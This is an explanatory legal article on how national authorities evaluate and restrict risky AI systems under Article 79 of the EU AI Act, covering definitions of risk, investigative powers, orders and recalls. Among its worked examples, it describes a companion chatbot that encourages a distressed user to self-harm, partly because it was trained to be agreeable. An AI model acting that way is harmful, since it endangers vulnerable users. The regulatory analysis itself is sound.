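# EU AI Act Article 79: how authorities deal with AI systems that present a risk

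## The product-safety law behind Article 79

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 79 sets out what a national authority must do when it has good reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, orders whoever is responsible to correct it. If they do not, the authority restricts the system or has it withdrawn or recalled. Other Member States and the European Commission can contest these measures under Article 81.

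Legislators took most of the Article 79 procedure from the laws that govern lifts, toys and pressure cookers, and many of its features make sense only in light of those laws.

### How EU product law works

Before the Union had common rules, a manufacturer who wanted to sell a boiler in several countries had to satisfy each country's safety law. Union harmonisation legislation, meaning EU laws that set common product requirements, replaced those national rules with one set for each type of product. These laws share the New Legislative Framework, which the law firm Travers Smith dates to 2008. ZVEI (2026), the association of the German electrical and digital industry, lists four acts as its basis: a 2008 regulation on accreditation and the CE marking, Decision 768/2008/EC on the marketing of products, a 2012 regulation on standards, and the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019.

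Under this system, the law states in general terms what a product must achieve, for instance that a boiler must withstand the pressures of its foreseeable use. Standards bodies write the technical detail, and a product that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to meet the law. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the requirements. It can do this alone for many products, but for more dangerous ones it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has approved for the task. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The product may then circulate throughout the Union, and no Member State may keep it out by adding requirements of its own.

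Public authorities mostly act after a product is on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation, requires each Member State to designate one or more market surveillance authorities and give them enough money, staff and expertise. These authorities check documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They cannot check everything, so they decide what to check based on risk, considering known hazards, a company's past breaches, consumer complaints and media reports. An authority may use evidence from another Member State without further formalities. When one authority has found a product non-compliant, the others must presume that it is, unless one of them has reached the opposite conclusion through its own investigation.

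A system like this needs a way to stop a dangerous product that already bears the CE marking, but a national ban is also the kind of trade barrier that the common rules exist to remove. As a compromise, Article 114(10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires harmonising laws to include, in appropriate cases, a safeguard clause that lets Member States take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, such as protecting health, subject to control by the Union. Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act together form such a clause, which is why a national measure under Article 79 is provisional and why the authority must report it to the Commission and the other Member States.

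### Software as a product

The AI Act rests mainly on the same Treaty article. Its Article 1 lists improving the functioning of the internal market as the first aim, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawmakers also had a practical reason to choose the product model, since AI was already a component of medical devices, lifts and toys, whose manufacturers had to carry out conformity assessments anyway.

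The Act's definitions closely follow product law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them as they now stand. The provider, who takes the manufacturer's place, is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. This applies whether or not they charge for the system and wherever they are established. Importers and distributors have much the same roles as they do for other products.

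A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Examples are a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants and a hospital that uses it to sort patients by urgency. Product law concentrates on those who make and sell products, but the way an organisation uses an AI system can also cause harm, so the Act gives deployers duties as well. Article 79 uses the term "operator", which covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. An authority can therefore address an order to a system's deployer as well as to its maker.

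Legislators also had to adapt the definition of a recall. In the Market Surveillance Regulation, a recall means getting a product back from its end user, which is of little use when the product is software running on a provider's servers. Under the AI Act, a recall can also mean taking the system out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal needed no change and still means stopping a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

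A laboratory can test one boiler and learn a good deal about the others from the same production line, but an AI system may go on adapting after deployment, its provider can change it quickly, and a pattern of discrimination may show only across thousands of decisions. AI systems also undergo less checking before they reach the market than the CE marking might suggest. The Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories it lists. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers of these systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Systems outside the high-risk categories undergo no conformity assessment, so market surveillance is the only official check on them.

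Article 79 does not apply to some AI systems. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or those developed solely for scientific research. It covers free and open-source systems only if they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules. For high-risk AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own approval regimes, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 79 is not one of them.

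### Who does the checking

Article 74 of the AI Act applies the general Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. In that regulation, "product" therefore includes AI systems, and "economic operator" includes every operator under the AI Act. This gives authorities the ordinary powers of product inspectors, such as demanding documents and carrying out inspections. Where the AI Act has more specific rules with the same objective, as in Article 79, those rules prevail.

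Article 74 also divides the work:

- The authority that already supervises a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, also supervises the high-risk AI in it, unless the Member State chooses another suitable authority.
- Financial supervisors are responsible for high-risk systems that banks and other regulated institutions use in direct connection with financial services.
- Data protection authorities, or other bodies that meet the same conditions of independence, supervise high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes.
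- The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the Union's own institutions, apart from the Court of Justice acting as a court.

Each Member State decides which authority is competent for the remaining systems, except where the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has taken over supervision.

If the law on a regulated product already has a procedure with the same objective and an equivalent level of protection, authorities use that procedure for AI in the product instead of Articles 79 to 83. The rules on medical devices would seem to be enough for a faulty AI component that might injure a patient. It is less clear that a procedure built around health and safety gives equivalent protection when the complaint is that a device works worse for one ethnic group, which is also a matter of fundamental rights.

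None of this works until a Member State has named its authorities, because without them nobody in that country has the power to open an evaluation under Article 79. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and the national arrangements came late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the delay in setting up national governance as one of its reasons for changing the Act.

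### From the 2008 template to the final text

Decision 768/2008/EC is a set of model provisions that EU legislators agreed to copy, with adjustments, into each new product law. It places no duties on manufacturers. Four of the provisions deal with dangerous or irregular products, and the 2014 Pressure Equipment Directive has all four. The Commission carried them over into its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

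| Subject | Decision 768/2008/EC | Pressure Equipment Directive | 2021 proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products presenting a risk, national procedure | R31 | 40 | 65 | 79 |
| Systems their provider has classed as not high-risk | none | none | none | 80 |
| Union safeguard procedure | R32 | 41 | 66 | 81 |
| Compliant products that present a risk | R33 | 42 | 67 | 82 |
| Formal non-compliance, such as a missing CE marking | R34 | 43 | 68 | 83 |

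Article 79 follows much the same sequence as Article 40 of the Pressure Equipment Directive. Under the directive, an authority with sufficient reason to believe that equipment presents a risk evaluates it and orders the company to act. If the company does not, the authority imposes provisional measures and informs the Commission and the other Member States, which then have three months to object. Under Article 41, the Commission settles any dispute. The main difference is that the directive protects persons, domestic animals and property, whereas the Commission's proposal for AI replaced these with health, safety and fundamental rights.

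Parliament and the Council kept this structure in the final text but shortened its deadlines and expanded the grounds for action. The 2021 proposal gave an operator a "reasonable period" to comply, as older product laws do. The final text allows at most 15 working days, or less where other product legislation sets a shorter limit. It also shortens the time for objections and for the Commission's decision when a case concerns a prohibited practice. The proposal listed only breaches of the high-risk requirements and defects in standards as grounds for a national measure, and the final text adds breaches of the prohibitions and of the transparency duties. It also requires authorities to pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups.

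Article 80 was wholly new. The legislators added it because, during the negotiations, they had allowed providers to conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Article 80 lets an authority test that conclusion.

### Which duties apply, and since when

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Articles 79 to 83 unchanged but altered the timetable around them.

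| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 79 itself, with the rest of the enforcement procedure |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems producing non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
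| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

This order matters because an authority can demand corrective action under Article 79 only after finding that a system breaches the Act, and a system cannot breach a requirement that does not yet apply. An authority may today evaluate a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants, and may well conclude that it presents a risk. Until December 2027, however, the authority cannot base an order on the high-risk requirements for data quality or human oversight. It would have to find a breach of a prohibition or a transparency duty, or leave the matter to those who enforce employment and data protection law.

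In the meantime, the newest bans are the most likely to give authorities work. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply to a provider that markets a system intended to generate or manipulate such material. They also apply where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures against it. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore be covered even though its provider never meant it for this use. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material.

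Older high-risk systems have a further exemption in Article 111(2). In its 2024 version, the Act applied to operators of high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if the systems later underwent significant changes in design. The Omnibus moved that cut-off to match the new dates for the high-risk requirements. A provider that puts a credit-scoring system on the market in November 2027 can thus keep it outside those requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age. The 2024 text also required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design had not changed.

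Article 111(2) may limit the use of Article 79 against older systems. Its exemption for their operators refers to "this Regulation", not only to the high-risk requirements. Read literally, it would also shield them from orders under Article 79, except where the prohibitions are at stake. A narrower reading is that it only spares them from having to redesign a finished system. The practical difference may be small, since an authority has few breaches to find without the high-risk requirements, but a provider facing an order would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

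### Plans to replace the Market Surveillance Regulation

Article 79 takes its definition of risk from Article 3(19) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which defines a "product presenting a risk". The Commission has been preparing to revise that regulation, and its 2026 work programme listed reviews of the regulation, the New Legislative Framework and the rules on standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes these as three separate initiatives grouped as the "European product act". A 2026 document from the Council of the European Union envisages one act combining the first two, alongside a separate, revised regulation on standards.

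A draft reached the press in September. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported that it included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*, gave 6 October 2026 as the expected date of the formal proposal. The draft mainly targets unsafe toys, cosmetics and electronics sold online from outside the Union, and its reported contents barely mention AI systems. It would also require an operator established in the EU to answer for an imported product, a rule that now covers only 20 of 71 harmonised product categories, according to the consumer organisation BEUC (2026). The AI Act already has a similar rule, under which providers of high-risk systems from outside the Union will have to appoint an authorised representative within it.

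Article 79 depends on the definition in Article 3(19). When the EU replaces a law, the new one normally provides that references to the old provisions count as references to the new ones. If the replacement repeated Article 3(19) word for word, only the reference would change. If it altered the threshold for "presenting a risk", the threshold for AI systems would also change, without an amendment to the AI Act. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has made ten proposals for strengthening market surveillance through the new act. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants any revision to take account of the specific characteristics of AI. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement, authorities work with the 2019 definition.

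## What it means for an AI system to present a risk

Article 79(1) uses the definition in Article 3(19) of the Market Surveillance Regulation but limits it to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority examining a chatbot or a hiring tool therefore has to apply a definition written with physical goods in mind.

### The definition in Article 3(19)

As the European Parliament and Council worded it, the definition has four parts:

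- The product could cause harm. An authority does not have to wait until somebody is hurt.
- The harm would affect an interest that EU product law protects.
- The harm would go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable.
- The harm could arise when someone uses the product for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

Article 3(18) of the same regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 3(2) of the AI Act has nearly the same definition. Neither provides a formula for combining the two. A hospital triage system that very rarely overlooks a heart attack may present a risk because the outcome is so grave, while another system may present one because it causes a lesser harm every day.

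The interests in Article 3(19) include consumer protection, the environment, public security and any other public interest that the law on the product protects. Fundamental rights fall under this last item. Article 79(1) then excludes most of the other interests, so an authority cannot open the procedure only because a system uses too much electricity. The scope is still broad, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers property, personal data and the rights of the child as well as non-discrimination. The Act's recital 5, which the legal scholar Smuha (2025) reprints in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, counts psychological, societal and economic harm as well as physical harm.

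The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, advertising and sales material count as well as the instructions for use. A company that markets a chatbot as a friend for lonely people would find it hard to rely on terms of service that call it a toy. Foreseeable use can go beyond the intended purpose. The AI Act's related definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. Article 3(19) also mentions the duration of use, which matters for a system that seems harmless in one conversation but may be harmful after six months of daily conversations.

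Neither regulation gives a figure for what is "reasonable and acceptable", so the authority has to judge case by case. What is acceptable depends partly on the system's purpose. An error rate that nobody minds in a music recommender would be unacceptable in software that calculates insulin doses.

### Similar terms with other meanings

| Term | What it describes | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
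| Presenting a risk | Any AI system that could cause unacceptable harm | The authority evaluates it under Article 79 |
| High-risk | An AI system in a category listed by the Act | The provider must meet the strictest requirements |
| Serious risk | A risk that calls for rapid intervention | Withdrawal, recall or a ban, unless something else removes the risk |
| Serious incident | Harm that has already happened | The provider of a high-risk system must report it |
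| Systemic risk | A general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities | The model's provider has extra duties |

Article 79 can apply to a dangerous AI system whether or not it is classified as high-risk. A system for grading exams is high-risk because of its use in education, even if it is well made and not dangerous, while a companion chatbot may harm its users without belonging to any listed high-risk category.

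An authority must carry out a risk assessment before it can call a risk serious. Under Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, it cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists or because the maker could have made the product safer. A risk can be serious even if its effects are not immediate. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, the authority can also require a warning on the website or app that offers the product, and have access blocked if the operator does not comply.

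Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They also include serious harm to property or the environment, which Article 79(1) does not cover. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, and the authority must take appropriate measures under Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 within seven days of the report. An incident is good evidence that a system presents a risk, but a freak accident may be weak evidence that the system will cause harm again.

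The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for models, such as those underlying chatbots, not for the finished systems that Article 79 covers. Under the Act, a model above a certain threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission (2025) notes that it can change this threshold without a new law.

### Risk is not enough for an order

A suspected risk lets an authority evaluate a system, but under Article 79(2) only a breach of the Act lets it order corrections.

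The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements and obligations, including those unrelated to the suspected risk. For example, an authority that suspects that a credit-scoring system discriminates may find instead that the system does not keep proper logs. On the wording of Article 79(2), the authority can issue an order for that breach without proving discrimination. But if it later imposes a measure and notifies the other Member States, it must describe the risk, so its case would be weak without evidence of one.

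Different provisions apply depending on whether the authority finds a risk, a breach or both:

| | The system breaches the Act | The system complies with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| **It presents a risk** | Article 79 | Article 82 if it is high-risk; otherwise the Act provides for no order |
| **It presents no risk** | Article 83 for formal defects; the Market Surveillance Regulation for other breaches | No action |

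Under Article 82, an authority can order an operator to act even if the AI system complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 82* requires the authority to first evaluate the system under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects the fundamental rights concerned. The authority can then require the operator to remove the risk. Article 82 also covers "other aspects of public interest protection", so an authority that starts by investigating a suspected danger to health could end up acting on environmental damage. The article does not specify what happens if the operator refuses. The authority would probably have to use Article 16(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which provides for withdrawal, recall or a ban where a risk persists.

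The European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven paperwork defects, including a missing CE marking, an incorrect declaration of conformity and a failure to register the system in the EU database. The authority does not need to suspect any danger to act on them. If a breach involves neither paperwork nor danger, Article 16(1)(b) of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows corrective action against any product that does not conform to the law.

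Article 80 can change which of these provisions applies. Suppose a provider has classed its recruitment tool as not high-risk because the tool only puts CVs into a uniform format. If an authority has sufficient reason to think the tool actually ranks applicants, it checks the classification. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, the provider must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, and the tool, which seemed to comply with the Act, will usually turn out to breach it. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the tool to avoid those requirements.

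Authorities now have less information when they look for wrong classifications. Providers must still register these systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the summary of the provider's reasoning from the database entry. An authority must now request the full assessment to see that reasoning.

### A missing CE marking and a flawed diagnostic system

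The simplest case is a high-risk system that lacks only its CE marking. Suppose that, once the high-risk requirements apply, the provider of an exam-grading system completes the conformity assessment but forgets the marking. Under Article 83, the authority gives the provider a deadline to add it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled. But its measures must be proportionate, and a recall would be hard to justify if nothing else is wrong with the system.

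A diagnostic system that works badly for one group of patients takes more analysis. Suppose software detects 95% of cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If nine in ten cases occur in patients with light skin, and the software detects 97% of those, it detects only 77% of cases in everyone else. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions for high-risk status. The software meets one because it is itself a medical device, and it meets the other if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

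The authority would first check whether the provider had breached the Act's requirements to use suitable training data and examine them for bias. It might also trace the failure to a harmonised standard that tests only overall accuracy. The case would then stay under Article 79 even though the provider had followed the standard, because Article 79(6) lists defective standards among the causes of non-compliance. If the provider had met every requirement and the gap appeared only after wide use, the authority would need to use Article 82. It could then require the provider, for instance, to retrain the software or to limit the patients for whom doctors may use it.

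All this assumes that no equivalent procedure in medical device law applies instead. The AI Act's rules on incident reports suggest how a case might be split between the two laws. Providers of AI in medical devices have to report under the Act only incidents that infringe fundamental rights, so injuries are left to device law. By the same logic, authorities would handle the missed cancers under device law, as a danger to health, and could use Article 82 for the unequal treatment. Article 74(4) does not expressly divide a case this way.

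### A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm

A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm presents a risk to health. It is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III does not list companionship, so the authority cannot use Article 82. The authority can issue an order under Article 79 only if it finds a breach.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of the harmful manipulation banned by Article 5(1)(a) in its *Prohibited practices*. The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that goes along with a user's dark thoughts because its developers trained it to be agreeable may not meet the first condition.

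Article 5(1)(b) requires no such technique. According to DLA Piper (2025), it covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour in a significantly harmful way. It could protect a teenager, or an adult whose depression amounts to a disability, but is less certain to protect an adult who is merely lonely. The Act's transparency rules help only if the provider failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine.

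If the authority finds no breach, it may turn to Article 16(1)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires measures against a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of users, whether or not it breaks any other rule. If a product is dangerous only to certain users or in certain circumstances, the authority can require warnings or set conditions for offering it. These measures suit a chatbot quite well, and the conditions might include an age check.

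The provider would object that the Market Surveillance Regulation gives way where the AI Act has more specific rules with the same objective. Article 82 is such a rule, and it allows orders against compliant systems only if they are high-risk. On this view, legislators deliberately chose not to allow such orders against other compliant systems. The authority could answer that Article 82 covers only high-risk systems and leaves the Regulation's general rule in place for the rest, especially as Article 74 applies the Regulation to all AI systems within the Act's scope. The authority's reading seems to fit the aim of protecting health better, but neither text settles the point.

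Authorities can also act under the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe. The AI Act calls that regulation a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 166*. The European Commission's *General Product Safety Regulation FAQ* confirms that the regulation covers risks to mental as well as physical health. Any unsafe product breaches the regulation, so the authority does not need to find a breach of the AI Act.

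It is unclear whether a chatbot is a "product". The definition does not mention software, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* describes an earlier general consensus that the law covered software only as part of a physical product. The Commission has since taken a wider view in its guidelines, which include pure software. Taylor Wessing (2025) considers this questionable given how the regulation came about. Clifford Chance's *New EU product safety guidelines released* (2026) nevertheless advises companies to consider mental health and AI-related risks when designing products. A provider that ignored the guidelines would be relying on a court to reject the Commission's view.

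### A hiring filter used before December 2027

A recruitment tool that marks down applicants over fifty presents a risk to a fundamental right, but the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to it.

The Act's prohibitions are unlikely to cover a filter that ranks CVs. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities concerns systems that distort people's behaviour, and the filter does not influence what applicants do. A tool that penalised applicants for unrelated conduct in their private lives might fall under the ban on social scoring, and one that read candidates' emotions from their faces might fall under the ban on inferring emotions at the workplace, but an ordinary CV filter does neither.

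The other product laws don't cover this case either. Article 16(1)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation protects the health or safety of users, and the user here is the employer. The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers' health and safety, not their chances of getting a job.

Equality and data protection law still apply alongside the AI Act. EU law prohibits age discrimination in access to employment. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and a data protection authority can order an employer to stop processing applicants' data unlawfully. However, these laws mainly bind the employer, so a successful claim against one company does not stop the provider from selling the filter to others.

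An Article 79 evaluation may still be worthwhile, because the market surveillance authority must inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the Omnibus's new version of Article 77, those bodies can now request documents from the authority whether or not a system is high-risk. An equality body could therefore obtain evidence that a rejected applicant could not. But it can request only documents that exist under the AI Act, and the filter's provider does not yet have to write the technical documentation that would be most useful.

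### Using Articles 80 and 82 early

Article 82 would solve the problem of the hiring filter if authorities could use it now. Article 80 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, and the same general date covers Article 82. But both articles depend on the concept of a high-risk system, and the Omnibus postponed the Article 6 rules for classifying such systems, along with the requirements.

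Authorities probably cannot use Article 80 until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Article 80 lets an authority review a provider's classification under Article 6(3), and a provider cannot make that classification before Article 6(3) applies. Even if an authority concluded that a system was high-risk, it could only order the provider to meet requirements that are not yet binding.

The case for using Article 82 early is stronger, because an order under it does not depend on those requirements. An authority could argue that the filter complies with everything in the Act that currently applies, belongs to a category on the Annex III list, and presents a risk. It could also point to Article 111(2), which describes systems as "high-risk" even when they reach the market before the classification rules apply. The term can therefore describe a category before it has legal consequences.

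However, legislators postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready, and because they wanted to give providers time. An early order under Article 82 could require a provider to correct the same bias that the postponed rules address. It would also rest on a classification that no provision yet makes. An authority that issued one would face a serious risk of losing in court, and authorities are more likely to start using Article 82 when the classification rules begin to apply.

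### Acceptable risk and fundamental rights

Smuha calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Some legal scholars think this approach is poorly suited to fundamental rights. Product safety law accepts some harm. For example, people still use ladders even though some of them fall. But an applicant whom a system rejects because of her ethnicity is wronged even if it treated the other thousand applicants fairly, so it seems odd to ask how much discrimination of this kind is acceptable.

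Some risks are also hard to measure. An engineer can test how often a brake fails, but has no comparable scale for weighing a loss of privacy against an unfair refusal of credit. Averages can also hide failures. The melanoma software's 95% score looks good because the patients it fails make up a small part of that figure.

Fundamental rights law also weighs interests against each other. The Charter permits proportionate limits on most rights, and a rule that indirectly disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. An authority can therefore read "acceptable" as "legally justified", which would make any unlawful discrimination unacceptable. Because authorities must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, they have reason not to rely on averages. They must also cooperate with rights bodies, which have expertise that product inspectors may lack.

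This answers the objection fairly well for Article 79, where the threshold only determines whether the authority examines a system, and a breach of the Act determines whether it can issue an order. It is less convincing for Article 82, where the authority has no breach to rely on and must itself decide that a risk to someone's rights is unacceptable. The authority must consult the national rights body first, but Article 82 does not require it to follow the advice.

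## From suspicion to recall: the national procedure

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate an AI system when the authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. The AI Act does not define the phrase. The evaluation is meant to establish the facts, so the authority presumably does not need proof beforehand. The Market Surveillance Regulation of the European Parliament and Council also lets the authority use any document, statement or intelligence as evidence, in any format.

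### Where the suspicion comes from

Once the high-risk rules apply, many warnings should come from companies themselves. Under Article 73, providers usually have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Even before anyone is harmed, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk, in the sense of Article 79, must investigate immediately and inform the authority. A deployer with reason to expect such a risk must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority. These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably produce few reports before December 2027.

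Until then, authorities depend more on outsiders. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has breached the Act. The complainant need not be a victim, so a competitor, a trade union or a researcher who has tested the system can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an evaluation or a decision.

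Equality bodies, data protection authorities and market surveillance authorities in other countries may also pass on what they find in their own cases. An authority can start an investigation on its own initiative, for example after a newspaper report.

### Powers to investigate

Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the minimum powers that Member States must give their authorities. Authorities can demand documents, technical specifications and data. They can also inspect business premises unannounced, obtain samples under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer those samples. For example, an inspector can open a chatbot account under another name and see how the chatbot answers a user who claims to be thirteen. Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities carry out inspections and sampling remotely.

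Member States may require an authority to get a court's approval before it uses these powers. The Danish act that supplements the AI Act, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), lets authorities enter business premises for inspections at any time without a court order. They may examine an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts, and the police help if necessary.

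For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) of the AI Act also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. To obtain source code, an authority must make a reasoned request under Article 74(13) and show that it needs the code to assess the system against the high-risk requirements. It must also have tried testing the system and checking the provider's data and documents, and found these insufficient. These conditions may restrict authorities less than they seem to, because the code of a machine-learning system usually reveals less about its errors than its data and test results do. It is less clear whether "source code" includes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. An authority might need the weights to run its own tests without the provider watching.

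Neither provision covers systems outside the high-risk categories. For a companion chatbot, for example, the authority has to rely on its general power to demand information, which expressly covers access to software only when the software is embedded in a product.

Article 79(2) requires authorities to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups but does not define them. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) offers some guidance. The requirement does not lower the threshold for an order, but it will probably influence which cases a busy authority takes first and how it tests a system. For example, an authority would have reason to test a chatbot popular among teenagers in long conversations with simulated teenage users, even if most customers are adults.

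### The role of fundamental rights bodies

The market surveillance authority must cooperate on fundamental rights with national bodies such as equality bodies. These bodies can help it establish a breach, but only the market surveillance authority issues the order.

When these bodies request documents under the amended Article 77, the market surveillance authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer. The European Parliament and Council also require the material to be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. According to the recitals, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. For example, a data protection authority investigating a hiring tool can still use its powers under data protection law.

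The new arrangement gives companies a single point of contact for requests under the Act, and the authority learns early about the rights bodies' concerns. But those bodies now depend on how quickly the authority responds, and in a country that has not named the competent authority, they have nobody to ask. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, Article 77(3) lets a rights body ask the authority to organise technical tests.

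### The order and its deadline

After finding a breach, the authority must without undue delay order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days or any shorter limit in the relevant product law. Article 79 does not provide for an extension.

Fifteen working days is enough to add a missing notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, but rarely enough to collect new training data, retrain a model and test it again. A provider that needs more time can still comply by taking the system off the market, or perhaps by switching off the faulty function, until the fault is repaired. For serious faults, the deadline therefore mainly limits how long the system may go on causing harm, rather than how long the repair may take.

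An order to the deployer is sometimes quicker than one to the provider. For example, Article 5 prohibits schools from using software to read pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a school breaks this rule, an order to the school may end the practice sooner than a dispute with a provider on another continent.

Under Article 79(4), an operator that receives an order must correct all the affected systems it has made available anywhere in the Union. A provider ordered to fix a fault in Austria, for example, must also fix it in the version it sells in Spain. This duty has little effect on most deployers, because they use systems without supplying them to others.

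If the operator does not take adequate corrective action in time, Article 79(5) requires the authority to impose provisional measures, which cover only the authority's national market. The authority decides what counts as adequate. A filter that blocks the exact prompts in the inspector's report but lets through a slight rewording would probably not be adequate.

### Withdrawing and recalling software

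Withdrawal means the same for AI systems as for physical goods, but Article 3(16) of the AI Act defines recall more broadly, to include disabling a system or taking it out of service. The steps each measure involves depend on how the provider supplies the system.

| Form of the system | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider stops offering it to new customers | The provider cuts off existing customers |
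| Downloaded software | The provider and download sites remove the files | Deployers delete their copies, or the provider disables them remotely |
| Part of a product, such as a lift | The manufacturer stops supplying lifts that contain it | The manufacturer disables or replaces it in lifts already installed |

A hosted service is the easiest to recall, because the provider can disable it for everyone at once. The provider may try to comply with a national ban by blocking users in that country only, but users can often get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Blocking one country would also not meet the provider's duty to correct the system across the Union.

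Downloaded models cause the most difficulty. Article 79 covers AI systems, so an authority would normally act against a program built on a model rather than the model file itself. If the program runs entirely on customers' computers, the provider may have no way to disable it. The provider can publish a warning and ask customers to delete the program, but copies will remain, and people may already have shared them. Withdrawal still slows the spread of new copies, but a recall depends largely on customers' cooperation.

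When an AI system is part of a larger product, Article 79(5) allows the authority to withdraw "the product or the standalone AI system". Proportionality would usually favour disabling only the AI if the product can work safely without it. A lift might go back to conventional controls, but a diagnostic device that consists of little more than its AI would have to go out of service. Article 79 does not apply to high-risk AI in industrial machinery, because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's Annex I that also contains the laws on cars and aircraft.

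The AI Act's definition of recall refers to systems made available to deployers, and someone who uses an app only for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Read literally, the definition does not allow an authority to recall an app from private phones. The authority could argue that the wider term "end user" in the Market Surveillance Regulation fills this gap. It may not need that argument for a hosted app, because a ban on supplying the service would also stop the provider from serving existing users.

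### The right to be heard, and fines

An operator that receives an order has the rights set out in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, communicate it without delay, and tell the operator which remedies national law offers and the deadlines for using them. Before it decides, it must give the operator at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. In that case, it must hear the operator as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

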